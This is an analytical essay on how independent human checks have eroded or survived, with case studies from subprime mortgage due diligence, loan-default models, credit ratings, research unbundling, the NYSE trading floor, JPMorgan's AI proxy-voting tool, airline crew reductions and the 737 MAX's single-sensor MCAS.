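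The bank paid Clayton a standard fee for each loan, whatever the grade, so Clayton had no direct reason to be lenient. But Clayton was much less independent in the raw data it used. It did not check that the documents in the file were genuine, so a forged payslip would have fooled it as easily as it fooled the lender.

Clayton reviewed about 911,000 loans between January 2006 and June 2007. It graded 54 per cent of them 1, 18 per cent 2 and 28 per cent 3, according to the hearing transcript in *Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission* (Mehta, 2010). The banks used waivers to accept 39 per cent of the loans graded 3, or 11 per cent of all the loans Clayton reviewed. The commission's chapter *All In* gives the figures for individual banks.

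| Bank | Clayton rejected | Bank waived in, as a share of rejected loans | Still rejected after waivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citigroup | 42% | 31% | 29% |
| Deutsche Bank | 35% | 50% | 17% |
| JP Morgan | 27% | 51% | 13% |
| Goldman Sachs | 23% | 29% | 16% |
| All banks in the sample | 28% | 39% | 17% |

These figures are easy to misread. The 46 per cent of loans that didn't get a 1, which HousingWire called "bad loans", included 18 percentage points that got a 2. Beal told the commission that a 3 didn't mean a borrower was likely to default. A bank can also have a high waiver rate because it is strict. Deutsche Bank told Clayton to fail loans for more reasons than most clients did, and took away Clayton's discretion to award a 2, so that the bank could look at the doubtful loans itself.

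The small samples probably let through more bad loans than the waivers, which have attracted most of the attention. Keith Johnson, Clayton's former president, recalled samples of 50 to 100 per cent of loans in the 1980s. His dates may be a little off, since he also remembered hiring Clayton in the 1980s and the company was founded in 1990. By 2006 samples were about 10 per cent, and Johnson confirmed that banks did nothing about the loans outside the sample.

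Suppose a bank buys 1,000 loans and has Clayton check 100 of them. Clayton rejects 28, of which the bank waives in 11 and drops 17. If the other 900 loans are just as bad, 252 of them would also fail the check. The securities then contain 263 substandard loans out of 983, or 27 per cent, barely below the original 28 per cent. Refusing every waiver would reduce the share only to 26 per cent. Checking every loan, and waiving in the same proportion of failures, would reduce it to 13 per cent. In practice, the unchecked loans may have had a lower failure rate than the sample, because some banks deliberately sampled the loans that looked riskiest.

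A sample of 100 loans is too small to rid a pool of bad loans, but large enough to show that something is wrong with the pool. If the bank picked the 100 at random and 28 failed, it could be fairly sure that between 19 and 37 per cent of the pool would fail. The second source had therefore detected the problem. Beal said that some banks responded by asking for a larger sample. More often, according to Johnson, they used the results to negotiate a lower price. The investors who bought the securities were not told the reason for the discount.

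Some lenders also put rejected loans into the next pool they sold. Fremont Investment & Loan did this until a loan had been rejected three times. If each buyer checked a random tenth of the loans and accepted 39 per cent of those that failed, a substandard loan had about a 6 per cent chance of rejection each time. About one in 4,400 substandard loans would have been rejected three times in a row.

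### Whether competition weakened the loan reviews

Johnson told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that banks often waived in loans to protect their relationship with the lender, which might otherwise have sold to a competitor. He thought the lender probably had more power than the Wall Street bank. Kurt Eggert, a law professor who testified at the same hearing, said that lenders openly bargained over the checks, telling banks they would have to look at fewer loans if they wanted to buy them. Other observers told the commission that small samples were linked to lenders' growing bargaining power as the industry became more concentrated.

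This is almost exactly what the erosion argument predicts, except that the banks' main concern was losing their supply of loans to a less careful buyer, not saving Clayton's fee. The evidence is testimony given after the crash, though, and nobody counted the sales that strict banks lost. Johnson also had reasons to blame his clients, and he listed many other causes of the crisis, including low interest rates and weak regulation.

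The credit-rating agencies faced a similar choice. In 2006 and 2007 Johnson offered Clayton's data to Standard & Poor's, Fitch and Moody's, which he thought could use it to demand more protection for investors in securities built from badly made loans. By his account, all three said the data would be wonderful to have, but none adopted it. He thought any agency that used it alone would have given lower ratings and lost business to the other two. After a state attorney general took an interest in 2007, all three said they would require independent reviews. Two rival states might likewise be willing to keep a second source if both did so, even if neither would risk it alone.

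Simkovic tests the role of competition by tracing how the market changed. For decades the dominant buyers of American mortgages were Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-chartered companies. Simkovic finds that they monitored lenders and kept up standards while they had few competitors. In the mid-2000s private banks competed with them for loans, lenders merged and gained bargaining power, and standards fell at the same time. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac also relaxed their standards but stayed more careful than the rest of the market.

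The timing fits, but house prices, investors' appetite for risk and other things also changed in the same few years. Simkovic calls his evidence "not definitive" and uses it to argue for a single public agency. Not every buyer responded to competition by checking less. Beal said that as lenders' guidelines loosened, many of Clayton's clients added stricter standards of their own. Deutsche Bank also paid for separate property valuations, fraud tools and checks on whether borrowers lived in the houses.

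A comparison within Clayton's own work suggests that competition was only part of the problem. The same underwriters checked the same files for both poor credit and breaches of consumer law. Banks haggled over the credit faults, but when Clayton found a legal breach, most refused the loan because they could be held liable for it. Johnson said that the legal findings got "100 percent attention". Competition for loans was equally fierce in both cases, so it can't explain why banks took Clayton's findings more seriously when they would bear the loss themselves.

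Lenders' internal checks did no better. New Century, once the country's second-largest subprime lender, had a quality-assurance team that found severe errors in the company's loans. An executive who later became CEO recommended removing the team's results from the statistical tools that tracked loan performance, and the company eventually dissolved the team. Its internal auditors rated the lending department "unsatisfactory" in seven of nine reviews in one year, and the head of the lending subsidiary cut the auditors' budget.

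Clayton itself survived. In 2014 the mortgage insurer Radian agreed to buy it for $305 million, and by then larger companies had bought almost all the big loan-review firms, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *All the Major MBS Due-Diligence Firms Are No Longer Independent* (2014).

### A model that lost the people beside it

Loan officers were once a second source too. A credit score summarises how someone has handled debt, but it leaves out their income and can't show whether their employer is about to close. An officer who interviewed the applicant might find out. Economists call this soft information, meaning anything a lender can learn but can't prove to an outsider. Hard information, such as a credit score or the loan's size relative to the house's value, is easy to pass on.

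In *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009) studied what happened when lenders stopped collecting soft information. (This is Uday Rajan, not Raghuram Rajan.) In their theoretical model, a lender gets an applicant's hard information for free and can also pay to collect soft information. Paying is worthwhile when the hard information leaves real doubt and the lender will keep the loan. But investors who buy the loan can't verify what the loan officer learned, so they pay a price based on the hard information alone.

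Suppose it costs $400 to interview an applicant and check their story, and that this avoids an average loss of $1,000 on doubtful applicants. A lender that sells 35 per cent of its loans, and can't choose which ones, bears 65 per cent of the loss, so the interview saves it $650, more than it costs. A lender that sells 70 per cent saves only $300 and stops interviewing. Lenders sold roughly 35 per cent of subprime mortgages into securities in 1997–2000, roughly 70 per cent after 2000, and almost 85 per cent by 2006.

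Rajan and colleagues tested this idea on subprime mortgages from 1997 to 2006 that lenders had sold into securities. They could not observe soft information directly, so they looked for signs of its absence. If officers use what they learn in interviews, two applicants with the same score will often get different interest rates. Credit scores and loan-to-value ratios explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in interest rates in 1997, but almost half by 2006. The spread of rates among people with the same score also narrowed, and it narrowed faster for people with low scores, about whom an interview would reveal the most.

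They built a statistical model of default similar to those rating agencies used. They fitted it to loans from 1997 to 2000, when officers still had good reason to ask questions, and used it to predict which later loans would default within two years. It predicted too few defaults in every year from 2001 to 2006, and the error grew. The model predicted that about 6 per cent of loans made in 2004 would default, and nearly 14 per cent did. The errors were largest for borrowers with low scores and small deposits.

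The model's formula had not changed, and borrowers' scores had gone up, but the model had been trained on loans that officers had already screened. In 1998 a borrower with a score of 600 had usually also satisfied an officer who asked about their job, but by 2005 that was often no longer true. The model's accuracy had depended on the officers' judgement, which was not one of its inputs, and nobody could see how much that judgement contributed until the screening stopped.

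An AI could depend on people in the same way. Suppose a flood agency trains its AI on houses that inspectors have visited, and owners repair small cracks because an inspector points them out. Tests on past data will show that the AI does well without the inspectors' reports. If the agency then dismisses the inspectors, the cracks go unrepaired, and houses that look sound from the air start to fail more often than the AI predicts. The tests would not show the effect of dismissing the inspectors, because inspectors had visited every house in the data.

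### Other reasons the model could have failed

House prices fell at the end of the period, which a model from the 1990s could hardly have predicted. Rajan and colleagues therefore gave their model two advantages. They refitted it each year to all the earlier loans, and they included the change in each state's house prices over the next two years, which no real forecaster could have known. The table shows how far actual defaults exceeded the predictions, in percentage points.

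| Loans made in | Model fitted to 1997–2000 | Model refitted each year | Refitted, and told future house prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 14.7 | 8.3 | 4.9 |
| 2006 | 25.5 | 15.1 | 6.1 |

For 2006, less than a quarter of the original error remains, which shows that house prices caused much of the error in the last two years. Soft information could still account for a quarter or more, because a refitted model has also learned from loans that nobody screened properly. Loans made between 2001 and 2004 provide better evidence, because the model underpredicted their defaults even though national house prices were no lower two years after each loan than when the lender made it.

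Two further comparisons support the same conclusion. From 2003, the errors were larger for borrowers who hadn't documented their income and assets than for those who had. An officer's questions would have mattered most for the first group. Rajan and colleagues also used loans from 1997 and 1998 to predict defaults among poorly documented loans from 1999, then added the 1999 loans to predict defaults among those from 2000. The average error was close to zero in these tests, which covered a period when lenders' incentives stayed the same.

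They also considered whether cheaper funding had simply led lenders to take on riskier borrowers. Riskier borrowers should pay more, so this would have widened the range of interest rates among people with the same score, but the range narrowed.

The most serious challenge came later, in *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?* Kiefer and Mayock (2020) used a database that covered between 37 and 70 per cent of the US mortgage market, with loans made from 2004 to 2016. They found that both a traditional statistical model and a machine-learning method became much less accurate when predicting defaults outside the period they were fitted to. Private banks had almost stopped turning mortgages into securities after 2008, so if that practice had caused the failure, models fitted to later loans should have worked well, but they didn't.

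Kiefer and Mayock blame changes in the economy. A borrower's score and deposit mean something different when prices are about to rise than when they are about to fall. Using data from both good and bad years generally made the traditional model more stable but did little for the machine-learning method.

Their results show that a default model can fail without any loss of soft information, so the failure of the subprime models doesn't by itself prove that loan officers mattered. But their data begin in 2004, after most of the shift that Rajan and colleagues studied, and their results don't explain why interest rates came to follow credit scores so closely or why the errors were worst where interviews would have revealed most. Probably both explanations are right and nobody knows how much of the failure each accounts for. An organisation thinking of dropping its inspectors would have the same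 difficulty separating the effect of losing them from other causes, because the economy, the weather or the enemy will usually change at about the same time.

Competition isn't essential to this explanation, because a lender with no rivals would also have stopped interviewing applicants if it could sell the loans for the same price either way. In *Subprime mortgage crisis*, the University of Michigan's announcement of the research, Uday Rajan described the fundamental cause as a change in lenders' incentives that the models didn't account for. The commission concluded that human action and inaction were to blame, not "computer models gone haywire". The two views are compatible, since the models failed because people had changed what they did.

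### Ratings in place of investors' own analysis

Investors could have provided another check by examining the loans themselves, as they did in the nineteenth century. Simkovic describes how investors in the north-eastern United States and Europe bought individual farm mortgages from brokers in the west, and could review and reject each one. Then brokers began to put a few hundred mortgages into a trust and sell shares of the debt. Investors generally stopped reading the mortgages and relied on the reputation of the company that organised the trust. Standards fell, some trusts held mortgages that had already defaulted, and the market collapsed in the 1890s. A version run by title-insurance companies failed in much the same way around 1930.

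In the 2000s many investors relied on credit ratings, which the banks selling the securities paid for. The commission found that the agencies did not review the quality of individual mortgages or check that they were what the banks said. Their models used hard information such as credit scores and the location of the house. The lender's data, the bank's prospectus and the agency's rating all came from the same loan files, so an investor who read all three might have felt well informed without having an independent check. An index that tracked the price of insuring the top-rated subprime securities fell by about 45 per cent in the eight months from July 2007.

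Each investor had good reason not to check the loans. If a security contains 5,000 loans worth $1 billion in total and rereading each file costs $200, checking them all costs $1 million, or 0.1 per cent of their value. But an investor who owns 1 per cent of the security would be spending that $1 million to protect $10 million, and 100 such investors would spend $100 million to learn the same facts. One shared check makes much more sense, but the sellers controlled it.

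Investors also struggled to get the facts. According to Eggert, those who asked for details of the loans were told to take it or leave it. Some declined to buy, and a few worked out what was happening and bet against the securities. Grossman and Stiglitz expected this sort of profit to keep research alive, and for a few funds it did. But their research did not restore the check for everyone else because, according to Eggert, banks that lost wary investors looked for others who hadn't caught on yet.

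Competition played some part, since an investor who insisted on checking would have lost out to one who didn't. But cost and secrecy would have discouraged investors from checking anyway. Financial regulations that referred to ratings also gave them an official reason to rely on the rating agencies, though governments rewrote many of those regulations after 2008.

### Charging separately for research

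Fund managers also use outside analysts, who work for brokers and publish forecasts about companies. Brokers in Europe used to include the cost of this research in their trading commissions, which the managers' clients ultimately paid. From January 2018, an EU law called MiFID II required managers to pay for research separately. Many large managers paid out of their own profits instead of charging their clients, which gave them a reason to spend less on research.

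Yifeng Guo and Lira Mota found in 2021 that the law reduced the number of analysts following each company, mainly among large companies. Less accurate analysts were more likely to leave, and the quality of the remaining research improved. In 2020 Bingxu Fang and colleagues also found fewer analysts and more accurate forecasts. They saw signs that investment firms were doing more research in-house and that shares had become harder to trade.

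Whether this was a loss depends on how many analysts a company had to begin with. Suppose analysts are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of 0.5. Going from 20 analysts to 18 then raises the error variance of their average forecast by about 0.5 per cent, while going from two to one raises it by a third and leaves nobody to disagree with the remaining analyst. If the cuts fell mostly on large companies, as Guo and Mota found, investors probably lost little.

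Politicians still worried about smaller companies. Britain let managers pay for research and trading together again from August 2024, and the EU approved a similar change later that year. The episode is weak evidence that competition removes second sources, because a law started it. It does show that a second source can depend on its users not noticing what it costs. Once managers could see the price, they decided they had been buying too much, and judging by the accuracy figures, they were partly right.

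### Human traders on the New York Stock Exchange

The New York Stock Exchange's trading floor is a human-run channel that has survived for years, even though computers can match buyers with sellers much faster and at lower cost. In 2020 the exchange was the only one in the US that ran stock-trading floors alongside electronic trading, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Will U.S. exchange trading floors still be relevant post-coronavirus?*.

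The pandemic tested what the floor was worth. On 18 March 2020 the exchange's owner announced that it would close the floor temporarily because several people had tested positive for Covid-19, and the floor reopened on 26 May with a limit on the number of traders (Congressional Research Service, *The Closing of the New York Stock Exchange's Trading Floor*, 2020). Electronic trading continued throughout the closure.

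Share prices were moving wildly that month, so comparing trading before and after the closure would mostly measure the panic. In *Does Floor Trading Matter?*, Brogaard, Ringgenberg and Roesch (2025) used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in the stocks that lost floor trading with the change in a control group. For example, if pricing errors rose by 30 per cent in the control group and by 34 per cent in the stocks that lost the floor, they would attribute the extra four percentage points to the closure.

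Brogaard and colleagues found that closing the floor widened spreads, the gaps between the prices at which people can buy and sell a share, relative to the control group. Pricing errors, which are temporary departures from what a share is worth, rose by 2 to 6 per cent, according to the University at Buffalo (2023), where Roesch works. He attributed the effects to the floor passing on information in a way that electronic trading can't, and to clients being able to give a broker there some freedom to decide when and how to trade. The researchers used the differences between two partial reopenings to investigate why the floor mattered.

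The comparison is valid only if the panic would otherwise have affected both groups equally. If it hit the kinds of company that list on the New York Stock Exchange harder, the floor's closure did not cause all of the difference. The brokers also had to change how they worked at a few days' notice, so an exchange that closed its floor after years of preparation might lose less. The result also covers only everyday accuracy. March 2020 was a severe test of ordinary trading, but nine weeks is far too short to show whether people on the floor would notice a rare failure in the electronic system.

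A 2 to 6 per cent increase in pricing errors is small, but in a market of that size, avoiding it is worth a lot of money. During the closure, the exchange published its own study, which estimated that floor trading saved investors millions of dollars a day. That estimate deserves less weight than the one by Brogaard and colleagues because the exchange sells the floor as something its rivals lack.

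According to the same news report, closing the floor did not significantly reduce the exchange's market share. If customers valued the floor, we might expect some of them to have traded elsewhere once it shut. Perhaps they stayed because they knew it would reopen. But if they didn't notice the difference, or didn't care, the floor has survived because the exchange wants it rather than because customers demand it. Edward Tilly, who then ran the rival exchange operator Cboe, said that a trading floor would close when brokers no longer provided a service to the people who used it.

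The trading floor is evidence against the claim that competition always removes the slower human channel. But it is the last one left in American share trading, so a fair assessment should also include the floors that closed.

### JPMorgan's replacement for proxy advisers

A more recent case involves AI directly. Large fund managers vote on thousands of company resolutions a year, on matters such as directors and executive pay. Many buy recommendations from proxy advisers, and two companies, Institutional Shareholder Services and Glass Lewis, dominate the business. In January 2026 JPMorgan's asset manager replaced outside advisers with an in-house AI tool, Proxy IQ, for its US votes.

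JPMorgan had reasons to drop the advisers besides AI's ability to do their work. Its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, had criticised them for years. Many companies complained that the advisers made mistakes, applied the same rules to every business, and had conflicts of interest because one of them also sold advice to the companies it judged. Republican politicians objected to their recommendations on environmental and social questions, and in December 2025 President Trump ordered federal regulators to examine their influence. JPMorgan might well have dropped the advisers even if the AI had been no cheaper, so AI may have made the decision possible without being the reason for it.

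The advisers were also only a modest second source. They worked largely from the same public company filings an AI would read, so they did poorly on the raw-data test. JPMorgan gave up a separate supplier and a separate set of analysts. Incentives are harder to judge, because the advisers had conflicts of their own and JPMorgan's bank does business with many of the companies whose boards its asset manager votes on.

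US funds have to publish their votes every year, so researchers can compare how JPMorgan's funds voted in 2025 and 2026, and how often they departed from the advisers' recommendations. A change wouldn't show whether the votes had become better or worse, because there is no agreed measure of a good vote. For the erosion argument, it matters more whether rival managers follow JPMorgan, and whether those that do mention cost or speed, because one firm's decision can't show that competition is forcing others to do the same.

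### Which cases support the erosion argument

| Second source | Who paid for it | What took its place | Main cause of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan reviews by Clayton and others | Banks buying the loans | Smaller samples and waivers | Competition for loans, with losses falling on investors |
| Loan officers' enquiries | Lenders | Credit scores and loan-to-value ratios | Lenders no longer kept the loans |
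| Investors' own analysis of loans | Investors | Credit ratings | Cost, secrecy and regulation, with some competition |
| Brokers' research in Europe | Fund clients, through commissions | In-house research, or nothing | A change in the law |
| Floor traders in New York | Traders' clients and the exchange | Electronic trading, for nine weeks | A pandemic, and the floor reopened |
| Proxy advisers at JPMorgan | The asset manager | An in-house AI tool | Unclear: politics, complaints and AI |

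Clayton's case supports the argument best. Johnson, who dealt with the banks directly, said that careful buyers risked losing loans to careless ones. He explained the rating agencies' refusal of better data in the same way. Even in Clayton's case, competition did damage only where someone else would bear the loss. Investors also stopped reading mortgages three times in little more than a century, which gives the argument some further support.

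The New York trading floor counts against the argument. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which kept higher standards than their competitors, also count against it in part. But all three had unusual protection, since the exchange can market its famous floor and the two mortgage companies had enough bargaining power to insist on checks. The cases of the loan officers, the European analysts and JPMorgan's advisers count neither for nor against the argument, because other causes explain each change at least as well as competition does.

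Unlike the other checks, the loan reviews were also never abolished. Banks kept paying Clayton until the market collapsed, and its underwriters kept forming their own judgements and reporting them accurately. A regulator who checked only whether each bank had an independent reviewer would have missed the problem. The regulator would also have needed to ask how many loans the reviewer saw, how often the bank overruled it, and what happened to the loans it turned down.

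## What happened to duplicate checks in aviation

Airlines compete on price as hard as mortgage banks once competed for loans, but they need a regulator's permission to drop a pilot or a backup instrument. Even so, aviation has removed many duplicate checks since the 1940s, along with whole professions that provided them.

### From five people in the cockpit to three

A long-haul airliner of the 1950s could carry a captain, a co-pilot, a flight engineer, a navigator and a radio operator, according to Forbes' *Da li će putnički avioni sa jednim pilotom postati stvarnost*. Radio operators sent and received Morse code, and airlines stopped needing them once voice radio was good enough for pilots to use themselves. Navigators worked out the aircraft's position, and over oceans they often did this by measuring the height of stars with a sextant. Inertial navigation systems, which calculate position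 from the aircraft's own movements, replaced most navigators from the late 1960s.

The navigator was a good second source because the stars supplied raw data that no fault in the aircraft or on the ground could corrupt. Inertial systems were also independent, since they needed no outside signals, and large airliners carried two or three of them. Airlines had replaced one independent source with another that was more accurate and never got tired. However, if a crew typed the same wrong starting position into every unit, the readings would agree but all be wrong.

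Flight engineers, who monitored the engines, fuel and electrical systems, lasted longer because a rule protected them. *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement* (McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf, 1981) traces the rule to 1947, when US officials held hearings on whether to require a third crew member after a series of accidents to four-engined aircraft. Unions supported the requirement. Every manufacturer opposed it except Lockheed, whose Constellation already had a seat for an engineer. The only two airlines in favour had committed themselves to the Constellation. In 1948 the government required a flight engineer on all transport aircraft certified to take off at more than 80,000 pounds.

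In 1965 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) replaced the weight limit with a test of workload and certified the DC-9 jet for two pilots. The Boeing 737 followed in 1967. Unions then used their contracts to keep a third person in the 737 cockpit at several airlines. Arbitrators upheld this at United in 1970 but let Aloha fly with two in 1971, because traffic over Hawaii was light and the weather was good. When the Alaskan airline Wien cut its cockpit crews to two in 1977, its pilots went on strike, and a presidential board settled the dispute in the company's favour in 1979. That left United and Western as the only US airlines with three people in a 737 cockpit. A union contract could keep the third person at one airline, but that airline then had to pay a salary that most of its rivals had stopped paying.

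### The 1981 task force

In August 1980 the FAA certified the DC-9-80, a larger DC-9, to fly with two pilots. The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the main US pilots' union, objected so strongly that President Reagan appointed McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf and gave them 120 days to review the decision. They held ten days of public hearings, observed flights in two- and three-person cockpits, and tried a simulator of the upcoming Boeing 767.

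Most supporters of a third crew member argued that a third person gave an extra margin of safety when several things went wrong at once or a pilot fell ill, but they didn't claim that two-person aircraft were unsafe. They believed that automatic systems failed more often than manufacturers admitted and could add to the crew's work. They also argued that a third pair of eyes helped crews avoid other aircraft in crowded skies. They criticised the FAA's tests because the agency had not measured mental workload, had not used ordinary airline pilots, and had never compared crews of two and three in a full simulator.

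Manufacturers, airlines and many pilots replied that two-person crews had at least as good a record as three-person crews. They said automation had reduced the work, and a third person with little to do might get bored and distract the others. They also argued that if calls from the company or trouble in the cabin interrupted the pilots, the remedy was to stop the interruptions.

McLucas and colleagues accepted that both sides were sincere. They reasoned that airlines had no interest in saving a salary if it caused crashes, because crashes destroy public confidence and airline executives fly too. This argument is more convincing for airlines than it would have been for mortgage banks, which could pass bad loans to investors. McLucas and colleagues also noticed that pilots tended to trust whichever crew size they were used to.

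They unanimously concluded that the DC-9-80 was safe with two people and that a third "would not be justified in the interest of safety". They expected the same of the Boeing 757 and 767 and the Airbus A310, provided the FAA improved its certification tests.

According to the report, aircraft with two-person crews made 42 per cent of scheduled airline passenger departures in 1980, and there was no fatal accident in more than four million flights. Those flights include ones with three-person crews, so the figure shows that American airlines were safe that year, but not which crew size was safer. The task force's own ten-year comparison is more useful for judging that.

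| US passenger jets, 1971–1980 | Two-person crews | Three-person crews |
|---|---|---|
| All accidents per million departures | 2.86 | 6.28 |
| Crew-related accidents per million departures | 1.46 | 1.73 |
| All accidents per million flight hours | 3.09 | 3.47 |
| Crew-related accidents per million flight hours | 1.58 | 0.96 |

Injuries from turbulence on Boeing 747s, which had three-person crews, account for most of the gap in the first row. An accident counts as crew-related if investigators named a pilot or flight engineer as a cause or factor. Two-person crews had slightly fewer crew-related accidents per departure but more per hour, since they flew shorter trips. McLucas and colleagues preferred the rate per departure because most accidents happen near airports.

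These rates imply about 23 crew-related accidents for two-person crews and 51 for three-person crews. With numbers that small, the true rate per departure for two-person crews could have been anywhere from about half to 1.4 times the rate for three-person crews. The record could rule out a doubling of the crew-related accident rate, but not an increase of a quarter.

Some evidence suggested that the third person did notice things. In a confidential reporting system run by NASA, two-person crews seemed to report straying from their assigned altitude significantly more often than three-person crews. Among near-collisions that three-person crews reported and had seen in time to avoid, the third person saw the other aircraft first in 37 per cent of cases, about the share expected if all three were equally watchful. Nobody could tell how often one of the pilots would have seen it a moment later.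 The reports were voluntary and didn't record crew size, which the task force had to infer. The task force declined to draw firm conclusions.

The accident files were even less help. The task force's staff reread them and found that investigators had described what happened but had never considered whether a third person would have prevented it. Both sides had also chosen data that favored their own case. The FAA had reported a lower accident rate for two-person crews, but after the task force applied the FAA's own rules consistently and removed 50 accidents, the two-person rate was slightly higher, though not significantly so. ALPA's figures included propeller aircraft, which had more crew-related accidents, in the two-person group.

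On balance, removing the flight engineer looks sound. The task force wanted the FAA to speed up the introduction of collision-avoidance equipment, which US airliners later had to carry. It detects other aircraft from their radio transponders, so it works in cloud and darkness, where a third pair of eyes is of little use. The equipment replaced a weak human check with a stronger automated one that used different data. Boeing's 747-400 flew without a flight engineer from 1989, and airline flying kept getting safer, though for many other reasons too.

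### One pilot awake and one asleep

According to Forbes, Airbus and Dassault asked the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in 2017 to look at flying airliners with fewer than two pilots at the controls. One version, called extended minimum-crew operations, would leave one pilot in charge during the cruise while the other slept. Long flights now carry extra pilots so that crew members can take turns resting, and the manufacturers hoped to carry fewer of these extra pilots. A later step would be to have only one pilot for the whole flight.

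EASA commissioned a study from the Dutch and German aerospace research centres. *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) combines the study's literature reviews, interviews, large survey of pilots and two simulator experiments. It takes two-pilot flying as the baseline and examines how handling everything a crew may face in the cruise, from a routine call to a fire, would change if one pilot were asleep. In the experiments, the second pilot was away for up to 150 minutes.

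The hardest problem was detecting that the pilot at the controls had fallen ill. In a 1971 simulation, pilots took an average of 90 seconds to notice a colleague's subtle incapacity. No single instrument could detect every form of it, and pilots would probably refuse to wear sensors that tracked their heart or brain. Cargo flights have no cabin crew who could check on the pilot. On passenger flights, a flight attendant could look in every 15 minutes, but if the pilot collapsed at a random moment, the attendant would arrive seven and a half minutes later on average, five times as long as pilots took to notice in the simulation.

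The sleeping pilot may not be much help at first. Research suggests that sleep inertia, the grogginess after waking, can last up to 35 minutes. If the cabin loses pressure at 35,000 feet, a person has 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness. In that time, the sleeper would have to wake, understand what was happening and put on a mask. The lone pilot may also become drowsy. In one experiment, 80 per cent of the crews reported high fatigue during the single-pilot period, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep.

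Rutten and colleagues found no replacement for cross-checking, in which each pilot reviews what the other does and decides. A computer might check some predictable tasks, but otherwise a lone pilot would have to check their own work. During one simulated medical emergency, a lone pilot made a mistake in choosing an airport to divert to, and the crew corrected it only after the second pilot came back. Cross-checking is meant to catch this kind of error, though one case doesn't establish how often it would happen.

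Not all the results went against flying with one pilot at the controls. Lone pilots in one experiment rated their workload as comfortable, and crews handled an engine fire as well after an interrupted rest as without one. In the fire test, though, the second pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire started, and few crews took part. Current European rules let one pilot nap in the cockpit for up to 45 minutes while the other flies, so two-pilot flights already include periods when only one pilot is alert.

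The study concluded in June 2025 that nobody could currently demonstrate an equivalent level of safety. EASA agreed and said that new cockpit technology would first have to be proven in normal two-pilot flying. It had already postponed its target date for a decision from 2027 to 2030 (Goytia, 2025, *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*). The saving may be smaller than either side assumes. Rutten and colleagues expected no economic benefit unless regulators also let pilots work longer shifts.

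Developments since then have mostly favoured keeping two pilots. In September 2026 the FAA stopped letting pilots fly alone in certain Cessna Citation business jets designed for two pilots, according to the National Law Review's *FAA Ends Single-Pilot Exemptions for Certain Cessna Citation CE-500 Aircraft* (2026). The agency had found falsified records and improper training, and thirteen of fourteen holders of one kind of exemption had lost it or failed to get it extended. The FAA also estimated that these jets had about twice the accident rate of some other small jets when one pilot flew them. This estimate compares aircraft types, so it doesn't show what a second pilot adds.

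AVweb's *Survey Finds Widespread Fatigue Among European Airline Pilots* (2026) reports that 76.8 per cent of 7,200 European pilots surveyed for their union federation had nodded off at least momentarily while flying in the previous four weeks. Tired pilots may have been more likely to answer. If the figure is even roughly right, the second pilot is often needed because the first is dozing. Manufacturers could fairly reply that planned sleep in a bunk is better than unplanned sleep at the controls, but this doesn't settle who would watch the pilot still flying.

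### Who had to prove what

The authorities applied different standards in 1981 and 2025. The American rule in 1981 required a manufacturer to show only that its proposed crew was sufficient for safe operation, not that two people were as good as three. Once the task force was satisfied that two were enough, supporters of a third crew member needed evidence of an added benefit, and the accident record contained too little data to provide it. In 2025, EASA asked whether one pilot would be as safe as two, so the same lack of evidence counted against the manufacturers.

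The task force could also consult the record of two-person jets, which had made more than 19 million departures by then. That record existed only because the FAA had let them start flying in 1965 based on workload tests. One-pilot cruising has no such record on large airliners. To be 95 per cent confident that it added less than one fatal accident per million flights, regulators would need about three million flights without such an accident, and someone would have to authorise those flights before the evidence existed.

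EASA's answer is to try the new systems in two-pilot cockpits first. This is sensible and could show whether a camera detects that a pilot is dozing, but it can't show how pilots behave after two hours alone, because every trial will have a colleague in the next seat. Lenders' default models had a similar weakness, since they were trained only on loans that officers had screened.

The second pilot may have survived mainly because the rule applies to all airlines, so none can gain on the others by dropping a pilot early. Unions have also helped. *RCO Update The Fight to Keep Two Pilots on the Flight Deck* (Francis, 2025) describes ALPA's international campaign, which the International Transport Workers' Federation expanded to cabin crew, engineers and air traffic controllers in December 2026 (ITF's *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*). Going from two pilots to one would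 leave nobody to take over if the pilot fell ill. This distinguishes it from the earlier cut from three crew members to two, which a sceptic could point out ALPA opposed just as firmly.

### One sensor on the Boeing 737 MAX

Anyone can check a rule about crews by counting the pilots, but outsiders have much more trouble telling whether a computer uses all of an aircraft's sensors. The Boeing 737 MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, small vanes on either side of the nose that measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that angle gets too large, the wing stalls and stops providing enough lift.

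Boeing added an automatic trim system called MCAS, which moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down when the angle of attack seemed too high. It operated only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up. The original design used only one of the two vanes that measured this angle on each flight, alternating between them. If the pilots trimmed the nose back up, MCAS could push it down again after five seconds.

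In October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX took off from Jakarta with one working vane and one reading about 21 degrees too high. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019 a false reading from one vane set off the same sequence on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, killing 157 people, although the other vane was again working.

Comparing the two vanes wouldn't have shown which was wrong, but MCAS could safely have done nothing when they disagreed. The version that the FAA approved in November 2020 compares the vanes, using hardware the aircraft already had, and doesn't act if they differ by more than a few degrees. It also pushes the nose down only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high.

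Boeing had intended every MAX to warn its pilots when the vanes disagreed. The software mistakenly tied this warning to an optional display of the angle of attack, which most airlines hadn't bought, so the warning didn't work on about 80 per cent of the aircraft. Boeing's engineers discovered this in 2017, decided it didn't affect safety and planned to correct it in a later update. The company told neither the FAA nor the airlines until after the first crash. Indonesia's accident investigators listed the missing warning among the contributing factors. Mechanics could also have used the warning, since the Lion Air aircraft had shown the same fault on its previous flight.

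That earlier flight landed safely. Bloomberg reported in 2019 that an off-duty pilot who happened to be riding in the cockpit helped the crew diagnose the problem, and they switched off the electric trim. A third person caught what the two pilots were struggling with, but one such case is not a good reason to bring back flight engineers.

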